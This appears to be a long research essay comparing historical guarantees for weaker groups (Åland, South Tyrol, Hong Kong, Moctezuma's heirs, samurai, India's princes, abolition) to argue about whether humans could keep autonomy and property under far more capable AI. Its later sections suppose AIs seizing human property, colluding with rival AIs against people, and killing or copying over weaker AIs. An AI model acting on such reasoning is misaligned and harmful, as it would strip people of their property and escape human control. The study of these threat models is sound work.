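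Åland never used its right to appeal to the League of Nations, though it had reason to. In 1924 Finland's president rejected 30 of the 62 laws that Åland's parliament sent him. A local newspaper called an appeal a last resort, and the islanders were busy building a government from nothing. Alarik Häggblom, who headed that government in the 1970s, thought the League's guarantee had still helped, because it made islanders feel secure enough to accept Finnish rule. But he also complained in 1974 that Finland still hadn't put the land terms fully into law, so the right of appeal had not secured everything the League promised.

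The League dissolved in 1946, and no other body took over its role. The Soviet Union objected when Finland considered a replacement. A 1950 United Nations study concluded that Finland still had obligations to Sweden, but that those to the League were suspended until the UN decided otherwise. Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantee "frozen". Åland's self-government has therefore lasted about eighty years without the guarantor that was meant to protect it.

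Part of the explanation is that Åland's parliament can veto changes to the law on Åland's autonomy. In November 2026 the Finnish government proposed a power to expropriate property there on national security grounds, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). The new law would need approval from Åland's parliament, and each expropriation would need consent from Åland's government. Nya Åland's *Åland får nytt skydd mot nationella säkerhetshot* (2026) reports that the bill is now before Finland's parliament. A reader's letter in Ålandstidningen, *Åland ska inte ge upp sitt förhandlingsläge* (2026), urged Åland not to give away its bargaining position after sixteen years of fruitless negotiations. Åland can use the veto to keep the autonomy it has, but not to make Finland agree to anything new.

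Åland is also demilitarised. The *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1922) has ten signatories, including Finland, Sweden, Germany, Britain and France. The islands command the approach to Stockholm, and a ban on fortifying them gave each state less reason to seize them before another did. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many in the Finnish debate have treated the ban as a problem for Finland's defence. An American professor quoted in Nya Åland's *Professor* (2026) replied that fortifying Åland would add a considerable diplomatic burden for little military gain.

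### South Tyrol

Italy annexed South Tyrol after the First World War, when almost 90% of its people spoke German. Mussolini's government closed their schools and brought in Italian workers. The South Tyroleans had a powerful kin state in Germany, meaning a state whose majority shares a minority's language or ancestry. But Hitler wanted Mussolini as an ally, and in 1939 Germany and Italy agreed that German speakers would have to move to Germany or stay and become Italian. More than 80% chose to go, though only about 75,000 had left before the war halted the transfers.

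Austria was a much weaker kin state and did much more for South Tyrol's German speakers. In 1946 it accepted that South Tyrol would stay Italian, and Italy promised the German speakers their own schools and self-government. Italy then gave most of the new powers to a larger region, where an Italian-speaking majority could outvote them. Austria took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, and the General Assembly told both countries to negotiate. Militants were by then blowing up electricity pylons, and attacks over the following years killed some 20 people. Italy pressured Austria by blocking its talks with the European Community.

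Both governments wanted to end the dispute, and in 1969 they agreed on a package of 137 measures. A new statute in 1972 moved most powers to the province itself, where German speakers are the majority. Austria declared the dispute settled only in 1992, once Italy had carried out the package. Either country can now take a disagreement over the 1946 agreement to the International Court of Justice. The province keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes raised there and is one of the richest in Italy. German speakers' share of the population had fallen to 62% by 1961 but was back to 69% in 2011.

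Italy was already a democracy when it evaded its promise in 1948, so democratic government alone was not enough. Austria's persistence probably made a difference, but so did the bombings and Italy's wider move towards regional government in the 1970s.

### Why the League's petitions failed

Poland signed the first of the League's minority treaties in 1919, and more than a dozen other states accepted similar duties. The larger powers mostly exempted themselves. Italy sat on the Council that judged other countries but had no such treaty itself, so German speakers in South Tyrol had no rights the League could uphold.

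A minority could petition the League, whose officials passed the petition to the Council's members for information. The Council could act only if one of those governments chose to raise it. Doing so meant accusing another state, often a useful ally, on behalf of people who could offer nothing in return. The League accepted 758 of 950 petitions as admissible, and 16 of those, about 2%, reached the Council's agenda. League officials settled some complaints informally.

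The historian Mark Mazower, whose work Spiliopoulou Åkermark reviews, adds that the League had few ways to punish a government. It did nothing effective when Poland carried out a violent "pacification" of Ukrainian districts in 1930. Its officials saw their job as helping governments meet their obligations, not as championing minorities.

The League's record was better in Upper Silesia, an industrial region divided between Germany and Poland. Under a 1922 treaty, a commission based in the region heard complaints from minorities on both sides of the border. Its Swiss president, Felix Calonder, received 2,283 petitions under the main procedure and settled 1,929 of them amicably. He could act without waiting for a government to complain.

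The treaty even restrained Nazi Germany for a time. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish employee dismissed from a department store in German Upper Silesia, petitioned the League. Germany gave way and suspended most of its anti-Jewish laws in that one district. It was still militarily weak, and the same treaty protected Germans on the Polish side. When the treaty's agreed fifteen-year term ended in July 1937, Germany brought the laws into force there too.

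Four great powers, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, were guarantors for Memel, a mainly German-speaking port district under Lithuanian rule. Their 1924 convention with Lithuania gave the district self-government and barred any transfer of sovereignty without their consent. Lithuania repeatedly broke the terms. In March 1939 Germany demanded the district and took it within days, and none of the guarantors intervened.

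### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own laws, independent courts and civil liberties for fifty years after Britain handed it over in 1997. The Declaration names no court to settle disputes, and a committee of China's legislature has final authority to interpret the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution. When the two countries signed, Britain's economy was larger than China's at market exchange rates, but by 2024 China's was about five times as large. Hong Kong had also become less important to China, because its output had fallen from about 18% of the mainland's in 1997 to around 2%.

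After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 without going through Hong Kong's legislature. The following year it cut the number of directly elected seats and began vetting candidates, and no court can review a rejection. The public now elects 20 of the 90 legislators, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026). Turnout for those seats in December 2025 was 31.9%. A week later the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to disband. In February 2026 the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, a British citizen, received a twenty-year sentence.

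Controls have since tightened. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026) describes a rule made in June, again without a vote in the legislature, that lets the city's leader treat any alleged crime as a national security case. Defendants in such cases can lose the normal right to bail. An EU report, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU warns of deepening erosion of rights in Hong Kong* (2026), found that autonomy and freedoms continued to deteriorate in 2025.

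Britain has protested, summoned China's ambassador and raised Lai's case with President Xi Jinping. In November a minister told Parliament that China was in an "ongoing state of non-compliance" (UK Parliament, *Sino-British Joint Declaration*, 2026). Hong Kong's government maintains that Britain has "no sovereignty, jurisdiction or right of supervision" there (HKSAR Government, 2026). Britain could not protect Hong Kong's self-government. Its most useful response was to open a route to citizenship for many residents, and well over 100,000 have moved.

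Hong Kong keeps some autonomy. Courts still acquit some defendants in political cases, and in September 2025 the legislature voted down a government bill on same-sex partnerships, a question on which Beijing had little at stake. The city also keeps its own currency and financial rules. The British finding that it still has a high degree of economic autonomy fits the rest of the evidence, though the campaign group Hong Kong Watch objected to it in *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*. China gains nothing from an opposition party in Hong Kong, but it does gain from a separate financial centre, much as medieval towns gained from Jewish lenders.

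### What the lasting settlements had in common

Åland and South Tyrol each had a kin state that cared about the minority and had given up trying to annex its territory. Both conditions mattered. Nazi Germany had far more power than Austria, but it traded away the South Tyroleans for Italy's friendship, and it used the grievances of Germans in Czechoslovakia as a pretext for taking territory. After the war, Czechoslovakia expelled nearly all of its Germans.

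The stakes for the majority were low. Finland's government loses little when Åland runs Swedish schools, whereas China's leaders saw free elections and mass protest in Hong Kong as a threat to their own rule. Population size doesn't explain this difference, since Åland has about 0.5% of Finland's population and Hong Kong has about the same share of China's.

Local control of schools kept the minority languages alive in both Åland and South Tyrol. Åland's land rules also made it hard for newcomers to outnumber the islanders, and South Tyrol divides public jobs among its language groups for a similar purpose. Demilitarisation helped Åland but can't have been essential, since Italy kept troops in South Tyrol throughout.

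The political scientist Dawn Walsh finds that ordinary laws protect self-government poorly because a new majority can repeal them. She calls a guarantee "hard" if a treaty or international resolution contains it, and "soft" if outsiders only help run the settlement or tie benefits such as aid to compliance. Soft guarantees can work as well as hard ones. Hong Kong had a hard guarantee on paper, but Britain could offer nothing that China valued more than control of the city.

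Åland and South Tyrol also belong to European democracies that have been at peace with their neighbours since 1945. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much the settlements added to that. The guarantors seem to have mattered most in the early decades, before the majority got used to the arrangement.

### Could another AI be the guarantor?

An advanced AI might let people run their own schools, worship and family law for the same reason the sultans did, if managing them would be a nuisance and people's choices about them didn't affect its plans. But self-government let the sultans employ fewer officials, and an AI might be able to administer human affairs with almost no resources. The AI could also end the arrangement whenever it liked.

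An outside guarantor would have to be independent of the dominant AI and strong enough to hurt it. If AI had far outgrown human power, no human government would qualify, so the guarantor would have to be another AI. Rivalry between strong powers can protect a third party, as the Haudenosaunee found between Britain and France. But a rival may prefer to make a deal with the other power, as Hitler did in 1939.

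Suppose a dominant AI would gain 10 by taking what people own. A second AI would lose 6 from the seizure, because it trades with people or fears it would be the next target. It would lose only 2 by preventing the seizure, so it would rather defend people than stand by. But if the first AI gave it 5 to stay out, its net loss would be only 1. The first AI would still gain 5, so both AIs do better by settling, and people lose what they own.

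Such a deal is possible whenever the first AI's gain is larger than 4, the amount the second saves by defending people. If people's property were worth only 3 to the first AI, it could not offer the second enough to make it agree. People would therefore be safest holding things that matter a great deal to them and little to any AI. They would also be safer if the guarantor cared about them for their own sake, since the first AI would then have to offer it more.

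The second AI might refuse the deal because it doubted that the first would stop there. That doubt gives people some protection, but not much. Hitler and Stalin had good reason to distrust each other in 1939 and still divided Poland. AIs might also trust one another more easily than governments do, for example if they could inspect each other's code or came from the same training. Two copies of one model would be poor guarantors against each other. People would do better with AIs that different developers built in different ways, though those AIs might still have similar goals.

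The guarantor would also have to stay strong. Britain's position weakened over forty years, but an AI could fall too far behind to catch up within months if its rival improved faster. The guarantee would need to limit how far either AI could outgrow the other, with inspections to enforce the limit. The Upper Silesian treaty suggests another safeguard: giving each AI something valuable that the other could damage in response to a breach. People would have to arrange this while the AIs still needed their agreement.

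A weak guarantor could be worse than none. If people openly relied on a rival AI that could not protect them, the dominant AI might treat them as part of the threat, as Ottoman leaders treated the Armenians.

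## Property and pensions of groups that lost power

Courts can reverse their rulings and guarantors can grow weak, but a group might still hope to live on income from property instead of work. Retired people already do this, protected by younger relatives and their own votes. It is harder for a whole group that the stronger party no longer needs or fears. Displaced ruling classes have come closest to that position, and several made detailed agreements about what they would keep.

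| Group | What the new rulers promised | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma II | Land, noble rank and permanent pensions | Pensions until 1934 |
| The city of Tlaxcala in Mexico | Its own Native council and relief from tribute | Until 1821, with some erosion |
| Japan's samurai | Yearly stipends, then government bonds | Stipends until 1876, bonds until 1906 |
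| China's Qing court | The emperor's title, a palace and 4 million taels of silver a year | 1912 to 1924 |
| India's princes | Titles and tax-free yearly payments | From the late 1940s to 1971 |

### Nahua nobles under Spain

Spain conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 but had too few officials to run central Mexico, so it relied on Nahua nobles to collect tribute and organise labour. The Nahua peoples included the Aztecs and many of their neighbours. A Nahua noble who became a Christian and swore loyalty to the Crown got much the same rank as a minor Spanish nobleman and paid no tribute.

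Jiménez Abollado (2011), in *Mercedes y privilegios para consolidar un mayorazgo indiano*, follows one branch of the emperor Moctezuma's family. His son Pedro received 500 pesos a year from 1550. In 1567 the Crown granted Pedro and his heirs 3,000 pesos a year forever, paid from the tribute of Native towns. He put this income in an entail, a legal arrangement that passed property undivided to a single heir and barred its sale. The family also recovered 21 estates at Tula through the Spanish courts and kept them until colonial rule ended.

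The Crown was buying out a rival claim to Mexico. It promised Pedro's son Diego Luis a huge income, which never came, to keep him in Spain, where he could not lead a revolt. In 1612 Diego Luis's children signed a deed giving up the family's rights to the empire in return for another 7,000 ducats a year. *Conde de Moctezuma de Tultengo* (Conde y Díaz-Rubín and Sanchiz Ruiz, 2012) traces the title of count, which the family received in 1627, to this deed.

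The money often came late. Treasury officials in Mexico City delayed payment, and in 1628 Spain lost the fleet carrying part of it. But the family had powerful friends. According to Chipman, a historian of the heirs, its members used lawsuits and well-chosen marriages to win pensions and titles. A relative by marriage became viceroy of Mexico in 1696. Jiménez Abollado (2018) found that the 1612 grant stayed in the family throughout the seventeenth century.

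Lesser nobles had no claim to an empire that they could sign away. *Guía del Archivo Moctezuma-Miravalle* (Garritz, 1993) cites the historian Charles Gibson's view that Native nobles had disappeared as a group by Mexico's independence in 1821. Spanish officials had taken over much of their work, and epidemics had emptied many of the towns that supported them.

Mexico abolished entails in 1823 and noble titles in 1826, yet it kept paying some of Moctezuma's descendants for another century. The payments may have lasted because they were seen as a debt. Deccan Herald quotes a researcher who describes one branch's pension, worth an estimated $60,000 to $90,000 a year in today's money, as compensation for the use of its land. New claimants were less successful. In the late 1880s José María Lizaula assembled documents going back to 1531 to prove his right to a pension, but the Supreme Court and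 the Treasury rejected his claim, according to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*.

Mexico's Supreme Court ended the pensions of Moctezuma's descendants in 1934. Members of Congress who wanted to save money had argued that Moctezuma was a coward whose descendants deserved nothing, according to the Evening Star's *Montezuma Pensions* (1934). Mexico had never needed the family to renounce anything, and the number of people it had to pay kept growing.

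Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, supplied the Spanish with thousands of soldiers. In return the Crown let it keep a Native council, reduced its tribute and promised never to hand it over to a private Spanish lord. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an amateur's comparison of several conquests, adds the right to bear arms to this list and asks whether Tlaxcala gained only at other peoples' expense. Some of its gains did come at their expense. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families won noble status and freedom from tribute by agreeing to settle the northern frontier, on land that belonged to other Native peoples. The Crown's continuing need for loyal settlers probably protected Tlaxcala's privileges as much as gratitude did. Disease killed most Tlaxcalans, and later officials imposed new taxes despite their protests, but the territory survived and is now Mexico's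 smallest state.

### Japan's samurai

When Japan's government abolished the feudal domains in 1871, it took over the stipends that the lords had paid their samurai, a hereditary warrior class. With their families, the samurai numbered nearly two million. They were armed, and most of the new leaders were samurai themselves, so leaving the samurai with nothing would have been dangerous. But the stipends took up about a third of government spending. In 1873 the government began conscripting commoners, and soon it no longer needed the samurai as soldiers.

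In 1876 Japan's government made the former lords and samurai exchange their stipends for bonds. Those with the largest stipends got five years' income in bonds that paid 5% interest, so their yearly income fell to a quarter (5 × 5% = 25%). Those with the smallest got fourteen years' income at 7%, which kept their yearly income almost unchanged (14 × 7% = 98%), but it had always been small. Most samurai received bonds that paid about 29 yen a year on average, less than a labourer's wages, and the price of rice doubled between 1877 and 1880. Many sold their bonds and looked for work. The former lords did far better, and some pooled their bonds to found a bank.

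Samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army crushed them. The government could then have stopped paying the bonds without much fear of another revolt, but it repaid them in full by 1906. Banks and investors held many of the bonds by then. The government wanted to keep borrowing, and a default would have frightened every lender, whereas ending the stipends had hurt only the samurai.

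### The Qing court

When revolution broke out in China in 1911, the Qing dynasty still held Beijing and much of the north. Yuan Shikai, who commanded its best troops, negotiated with both sides. The republicans preferred paying the court to fighting a long civil war, and Yuan wanted to be president. In February 1912 the court accepted a written agreement and the six-year-old emperor, Puyi, abdicated. He kept his title, his private property and, for the time being, his home in the Forbidden City. The republic also promised him 4 million taels of silver a year.

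The republic soon fell behind on its payments to the court, which pawned and sold treasures to pay its staff. In 1917 a general put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days. The republic left the agreement in place even after that, perhaps because many of its leaders had once served the dynasty.

Feng Yuxiang, a warlord who seized Beijing in October 1924, had no such ties. In November his soldiers gave Puyi a few hours to leave the palace. A new agreement abolished his title and cut most of the subsidy, and he apparently never received even the reduced sum. The two sides had sent the 1912 terms to the foreign embassies, but in 1924 the diplomats asked only about Puyi's safety. When Puyi abdicated in 1912, the court gave up the one thing the republic wanted from it, and the failed restoration later made him look like a threat.

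### India's princes

More than 500 princes ruled about two-fifths of the land in Britain's Indian empire, under British supervision. When the British left in 1947, the new Indian government needed the princes to merge their states into India. Most agreed within two years, in return for a yearly payment called a privy purse. The payments ranged from 192 rupees for one tiny state to more than 4 million for Hyderabad, which India had taken by force in 1948. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the payments and exempted them from income tax, and Parliament did not have to approve them each year.

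The princes' purses were an easy political target in a poor country with a socialist government, and several princes had campaigned for opposition parties. Cost was not the main reason for ending the purses, since by the late 1960s they took about 48 million rupees a year, around 0.1% of the central government's spending. In 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish them failed in the upper house by a fraction of a vote. The president then withdrew recognition from every prince, but the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election, won a two-thirds majority and had the constitution amended in December 1971, so the constitutional guarantee had delayed abolition by little more than a year.

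The princes kept their palaces and other private property, and were subject to the same taxes and land laws as other rich Indians. Some turned their palaces into hotels.

### Privileges and ordinary property

All these rulers paid for something they wanted at the time, such as a surrendered claim or a quiet abdication, and had less reason to keep paying once they had it. The Moctezuma pensions lasted partly because they cost little, but India abolished its princes' privy purses even though they cost little too.

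Ordinary property lasted better than special privileges. The samurai's bonds lasted longer than their stipends, and the princes kept their palaces after losing their privy purses. A government can cancel a privilege that only one group holds without alarming anyone else, but defaulting on bonds or seizing houses is harder because other people own them too. Ordinary property was still not completely safe. In 1946 Japan taxed the largest fortunes at up to 90%, and many former lords lost most of what their families had kept since 1871.

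These examples probably make a rentier's position look safer than it is. They leave out ruling classes that got no settlement, such as Russia's landed nobility. The groups they include also all remained useful. Former samurai served as policemen and teachers, and former princes sat in Parliament.

### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live safely among far more capable machines as long as the machines obeyed the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want neighbours who were good to trade with and didn't rob them. Few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values or look for a nation of weak and stupid people. A retiree would care less about finding work, but would still want cheap goods and safe property.

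Hanson thinks that while robots are only moderately capable, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expects people to become retirees, whose main concern should be that robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. A modest share of a very rich economy could keep everyone in comfort.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, says that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be worth far more to them than one that only traded with them. Hanson's comparison with retiring to another country also leaves out two differences. People who had retired among AIs could not move again if the AIs turned hostile, because they would have nowhere else to go. The AIs also might not expect to end up in the same position, whereas a country's inhabitants expect to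 grow old themselves.

### Why AIs might fear being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* starts from AIs that earn wages and own property. He argues that they would leave people's property alone because taking it would make every other owner, including the AIs, feel less secure. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal, but theirs requires AIs to want human labour. Under Assadi's, people could live entirely on income from their property.

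Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal land. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that everyone would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. Seizing Alaska would give each of the other 340 million or so Americans about $3,000. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a fall in output of a little over 3% for one year would wipe out the gain.

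Guive Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry, banning private trade and taking grain from peasants. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin soon restored some private trade.

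War and civil war caused much of this collapse. The policy also took from nearly everyone who produced anything, so it is weak evidence about taking from a small group that produces nothing. What happened to the old landowners is more relevant. When Lenin retreated in 1921, he let peasants sell their grain again, because the cities needed it and peasants needed a reason to grow it. He gave nothing back to the nobles, who had lived on rent from their estates.

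### A chain of newer AIs

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts the podcast, makes much the same objection about AIs. He argues that property rights encourage people to work and invest. If people no longer did anything useful, AIs could exclude them from property rights and keep the benefits among themselves, and an AI that still worked would have no reason to feel threatened by the exclusion.

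Suppose people own 2% of everything in an economy and AIs own the rest. AIs would gain by taking people's share unless the resulting fear destroyed more than 2% of the total. Assadi expects it to destroy more than that. Filan thinks the damage could be close to zero if AIs saw people as a separate case.

Assadi replies that AIs will become obsolete too. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, each stronger than the last. The A's still have work when B and C arrive, but one day they won't, and then they will live on their savings as people do. If AIs had already established that the useless lose their property, the A's would be next. The B's could expect the same later, as could any AI that expects something better to replace it.

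This is the strongest part of his case, because it gives AIs a selfish reason to protect people regardless of what people can do. But it works only if AIs keep their savings and care about their future after they stop working. Assadi notes that AIs might instead receive upgrades and never become obsolete. He answers that people might then be upgradable too, perhaps as digital copies of human minds. Filan doubts that upgrading people would be as easy, since engineers can design an AI for upgrades from the start.

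Assadi thinks that AIs at the top, even if they expect to stay there, might fear a strike by lesser AIs. In Filan's version, the best AIs do 60% of the work, lesser AIs do 40% and people do none. If the best AIs robbed people, the lesser ones might refuse to work for the same pay. Filan points out that the best AIs could kill the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the lesser AIs' computers, a temptation that human conquerors never had. Assadi replies that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so threatened AIs could leave nothing worth taking. He also expects small, cheap AIs to remain useful for simple work, so the best AIs would have to replace any they killed.

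Filan also worries that a single theft could start a chain reaction. He imagines each AI having a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property. If a hundred AIs chose independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning", but thinks the other AIs might police the thief to protect their own property.

The two also discuss whether people follow this logic themselves. People may soon live alongside AIs that outclass them, so they could stop killing pigs to set a better example, but hardly anyone does. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas every AI will know that newer ones are coming. He adds that pigs don't respect anyone's rights either. His first point doesn't explain why people who work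 on AI risk eat meat, since they have thought about future AIs.

### What Cherokee removal cost Americans

Assadi argues that total expropriation has rarely made economic sense for the conqueror. British rulers in India let many princes keep their lands, and Moctezuma's heirs became Spanish nobles. Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible exception, and attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and a lack of shared institutions.

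Assadi considers Cherokee removal a mistake even by the conqueror's standards. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could trade the rest, under some pressure, for ploughs and training. Assadi thinks the policy was working with the Cherokees until Andrew Jackson abandoned it. Nations further west then had good reason to distrust American promises, which made later wars more expensive.

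The war against Seminoles who resisted removal from Florida cost at least $30 million, about what the federal government spent in a typical year. But that cost came from Native resistance. Assadi's argument requires Americans to have stopped investing because they feared losing their own farms, and they did not. Settlers eagerly took up the Cherokees' land. And the policy he considers economically rational, though not just, would still have taken about nine-tenths of that land from the Cherokees.

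German Jews in the 1930s are a harder case for Assadi. The Nazi government forced many of them to sell their businesses for a fraction of their value. Other Germans kept investing, and often bought those businesses. Assadi quotes the pastor Martin Niemöller's warning about staying silent while a regime comes for other people, but Niemöller wrote it after the war, to confess that he and others had not felt threatened in time.

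### A city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, argue that AIs would not need to include people in their property system. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, they write that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens thinks he is a thief. In their view, AIs could likewise take people's property and still trust one another.

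If AIs could inspect each other's minds, one could check whether another meant to rob it or only to rob people. Two AIs could also jointly build a third to enforce their agreements. People could not safely join such an agreement, because they couldn't tell whether that third AI was designed to cheat them.

Assadi doubts that AIs will be so transparent. Today's neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that helped to build the enforcer might hide a flaw in it. So AIs may still worry about one another's secrets and broken promises. But this helps people only if it also makes the AIs cautious about robbing people, and an AI that feared being cheated by its rivals might see no connection between that risk and robbing people.

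Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board of written options. In their view, humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though nobody could predict exactly when the arrangement would end or what would replace it. They think a world in which people owned most things and AIs did all the thinking would be just as unstable.

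Being unable to defend property doesn't by itself make ownership unstable. Babies own houses and shares they can't defend, and other adults stop their guardians from stealing them. But those adults were once babies and mostly care about them. How much of the city the mice own also matters. If they owned only one small garden, they might keep it for a long time, because taking it would not be worth the trouble. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property through their earnings, which would reduce what they could gain from robbing people. But people start out owning nearly everything, so AIs would have the most to gain from robbing them early on.

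### What the argument needs

There must be many AIs of different abilities, with none able to dominate the others. A single dominant AI has no peers whose trust it could lose. AIs that could coordinate perfectly would be in much the same position, since they could take people's property together without risk of turning on each other.

AI must also improve slowly enough for AIs to spend years earning, saving and trading under human law. Assadi assesses the risk of runaway progress using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve AI software could make progress faster and faster. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 recently, but expects it to be lower when AIs have to work with a fixed supply of chips and produce their own data. He puts the chance of a runaway at 5–10%. Assadi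 published these estimates around the start of 2026. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, which would leave much less time than he seems to have had in mind.

To protect people's property from advanced AI, shared institutions would have to exist from the start. Assadi notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though he couldn't understand how Amazon runs its business. Both have always operated under the same courts. A society of AIs that developed separately and then met people would be more like the British in Tasmania, who shared no institutions with the Aboriginal people whose land they took. Sharing institutions may not be enough, though. The Cherokees adopted a written constitution and won their case in an American court, but were still forced off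 their land.

Under Assadi's proposal, people could own land, companies and shares, but not AIs. Filan asks why any company would then pay to create one. Assadi suggests training AIs to hand over their wages, or giving the company a share of what they earn. Filan replies that if companies could reliably train AIs to hand over their wages, they could also train them not to harm people, and property rights would add little protection. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift over later generations, and wants property rights in place before that happens.

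He does not claim that giving AIs property rights would make people safe. On AXRP, he put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs get these rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects that some people will still lose their property in future wars and revolutions.

The hardest condition to meet is that AIs must have no easy way to separate people from other owners, because humans and AIs are so easy to tell apart. India's government needed only a list of names to cut off the princes' pensions. Mixing people's and AIs' wealth in the same companies and funds might help, as the open market in samurai bonds did, but a computer can search a share register for human names in seconds. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, most other foreign owners left their money where it was, though some central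 banks bought more gold afterwards, partly for fear of being next.

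## Moral concern for groups that cannot defend themselves

Bargains, treaties and property rules protect a weaker party by giving the stronger one something to gain or lose. Some groups have had almost nothing to offer or to threaten with, and have depended on members of the stronger party who cared what happened to them. People would be in that position if advanced AI did not need them and they could not threaten it. Powerful groups often say they care about weaker ones, but they usually have other reasons for what they do as well, so the most informative cases are those in which they gave something up to help.

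### How much sympathy explains

Many accounts attribute moral progress mainly to sympathy. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1981 that reasoning about ethics leads people to extend their concern from family and tribe to nation and eventually all humanity. Baker's *What Helped the Voiceless?* (2020) compares such accounts with the history of two reforms, the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote to poorer people. It also covers, more briefly, climate policy and the regulation of genetic engineering, because both affect future generations, who can't speak for themselves.

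Baker judged the motives behind each reform by what had happened shortly before it, what politicians said at the time, and whether it came sooner where it cost less. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force. Russia's tsar freed the serfs in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War convinced him that serfdom weakened the country. That year, the US Congress proposed a constitutional amendment to protect slavery permanently, hoping to hold the Union together. Two years later, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln declared enslaved people in the rebel areas free and called this a military measure. The American states that passed laws to end slavery in the 1780s were those where Black people made up less than 6% of the population, so owners there had less to lose.

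Most extensions of the vote followed unrest or the threat of it. Baker concludes that the influence of excluded groups was usually a major cause of their inclusion. Some groups rebelled, and others were useful to people in power as soldiers, settlers or political supporters. Sympathy helped too, especially where campaigners were free to organise. Baker suggests, more speculatively, that much of the sympathy came after the reforms, because once a group has rights it can argue its own case, and the businesses that profited from its exclusion have gone. If so, past progress offers little reassurance to a group with no influence at all.

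This result depends partly on the choice of cases. Poorer men who demanded the vote were campaigning for themselves, so their pressure would be expected to matter. Governments regulated pollution and genetic engineering largely to protect people already alive, so those cases show little about what concern for future generations could achieve. A fairer test would use only movements whose members campaigned for somebody else. Baker accepts much of this, but replies that the shortage of such movements is also evidence, because elites with enough sympathy would have shared the vote without a threat of revolution. That is a good answer about the vote, but it does not show how much people can achieve when they do campaign for others.

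### Spain's New Laws

By 1540 many Spanish colonists in the Americas lived off an *encomienda*, a grant from the Crown that let the holder take tribute and labour from particular Native communities. Bartolomé de las Casas had held one in Cuba, but he gave it up in 1514, later became a friar, and spent most of his life campaigning against the system. He had no army and could offer the king little, but he could get a hearing at the royal court.

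In November 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which banned enslaving Native people and granting new encomiendas. Officials and clergy had to give up their encomiendas at once, and all others would return to the Crown when the holder died. Charles had a political motive as well as a moral one, since hereditary encomiendas would have created a powerful nobility across the Atlantic.

Colonists in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, and in January 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The king's envoy in Mexico met similar anger and suspended the most unpopular laws. Charles had already given way in October 1545, when he let encomiendas pass to heirs again. A new envoy to Peru used this concession and a promise of pardons to win over many rebels, and had Pizarro executed in 1548. Las Casas, by then bishop of Chiapas in southern Mexico, told his priests to refuse absolution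 to colonists who kept Native slaves. He met so much hostility that he soon went back to Spain for good.

Under the laws, royal officials still freed thousands of Native slaves in Mexico and Central America around 1550. But the Crown gave way on the inheritance of encomiendas, which mattered most to the colonies' leading families, and forced labour continued under other names. The king stood to lose little from the reform, but he needed the colonists to carry it out, and they stood to lose a great deal.

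Las Casas's concern was selective at first. He proposed bringing in enslaved Africans to spare Native people, and later bitterly regretted it.

### What Britain paid to end slavery

British abolitionists also campaigned for people an ocean away, and they won much more. From 1787 they organised petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar. By some estimates the slave trade and slavery brought in about 5% of Britain's national income. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished both because its sugar colonies were in decline. But Seymour Drescher later showed that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it, and most historians now accept that the campaign went against Britain's economic interest.

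The abolitionists did appeal to self-interest where they could. Their first bills failed. In 1806 one of them, the lawyer James Stephen, proposed a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, and presented it as a way to hurt France in the war against Napoleon. Many British planters were happy to see their foreign competitors lose workers. The ban ended perhaps two-thirds of the British slave trade, and Parliament abolished the rest the next year.

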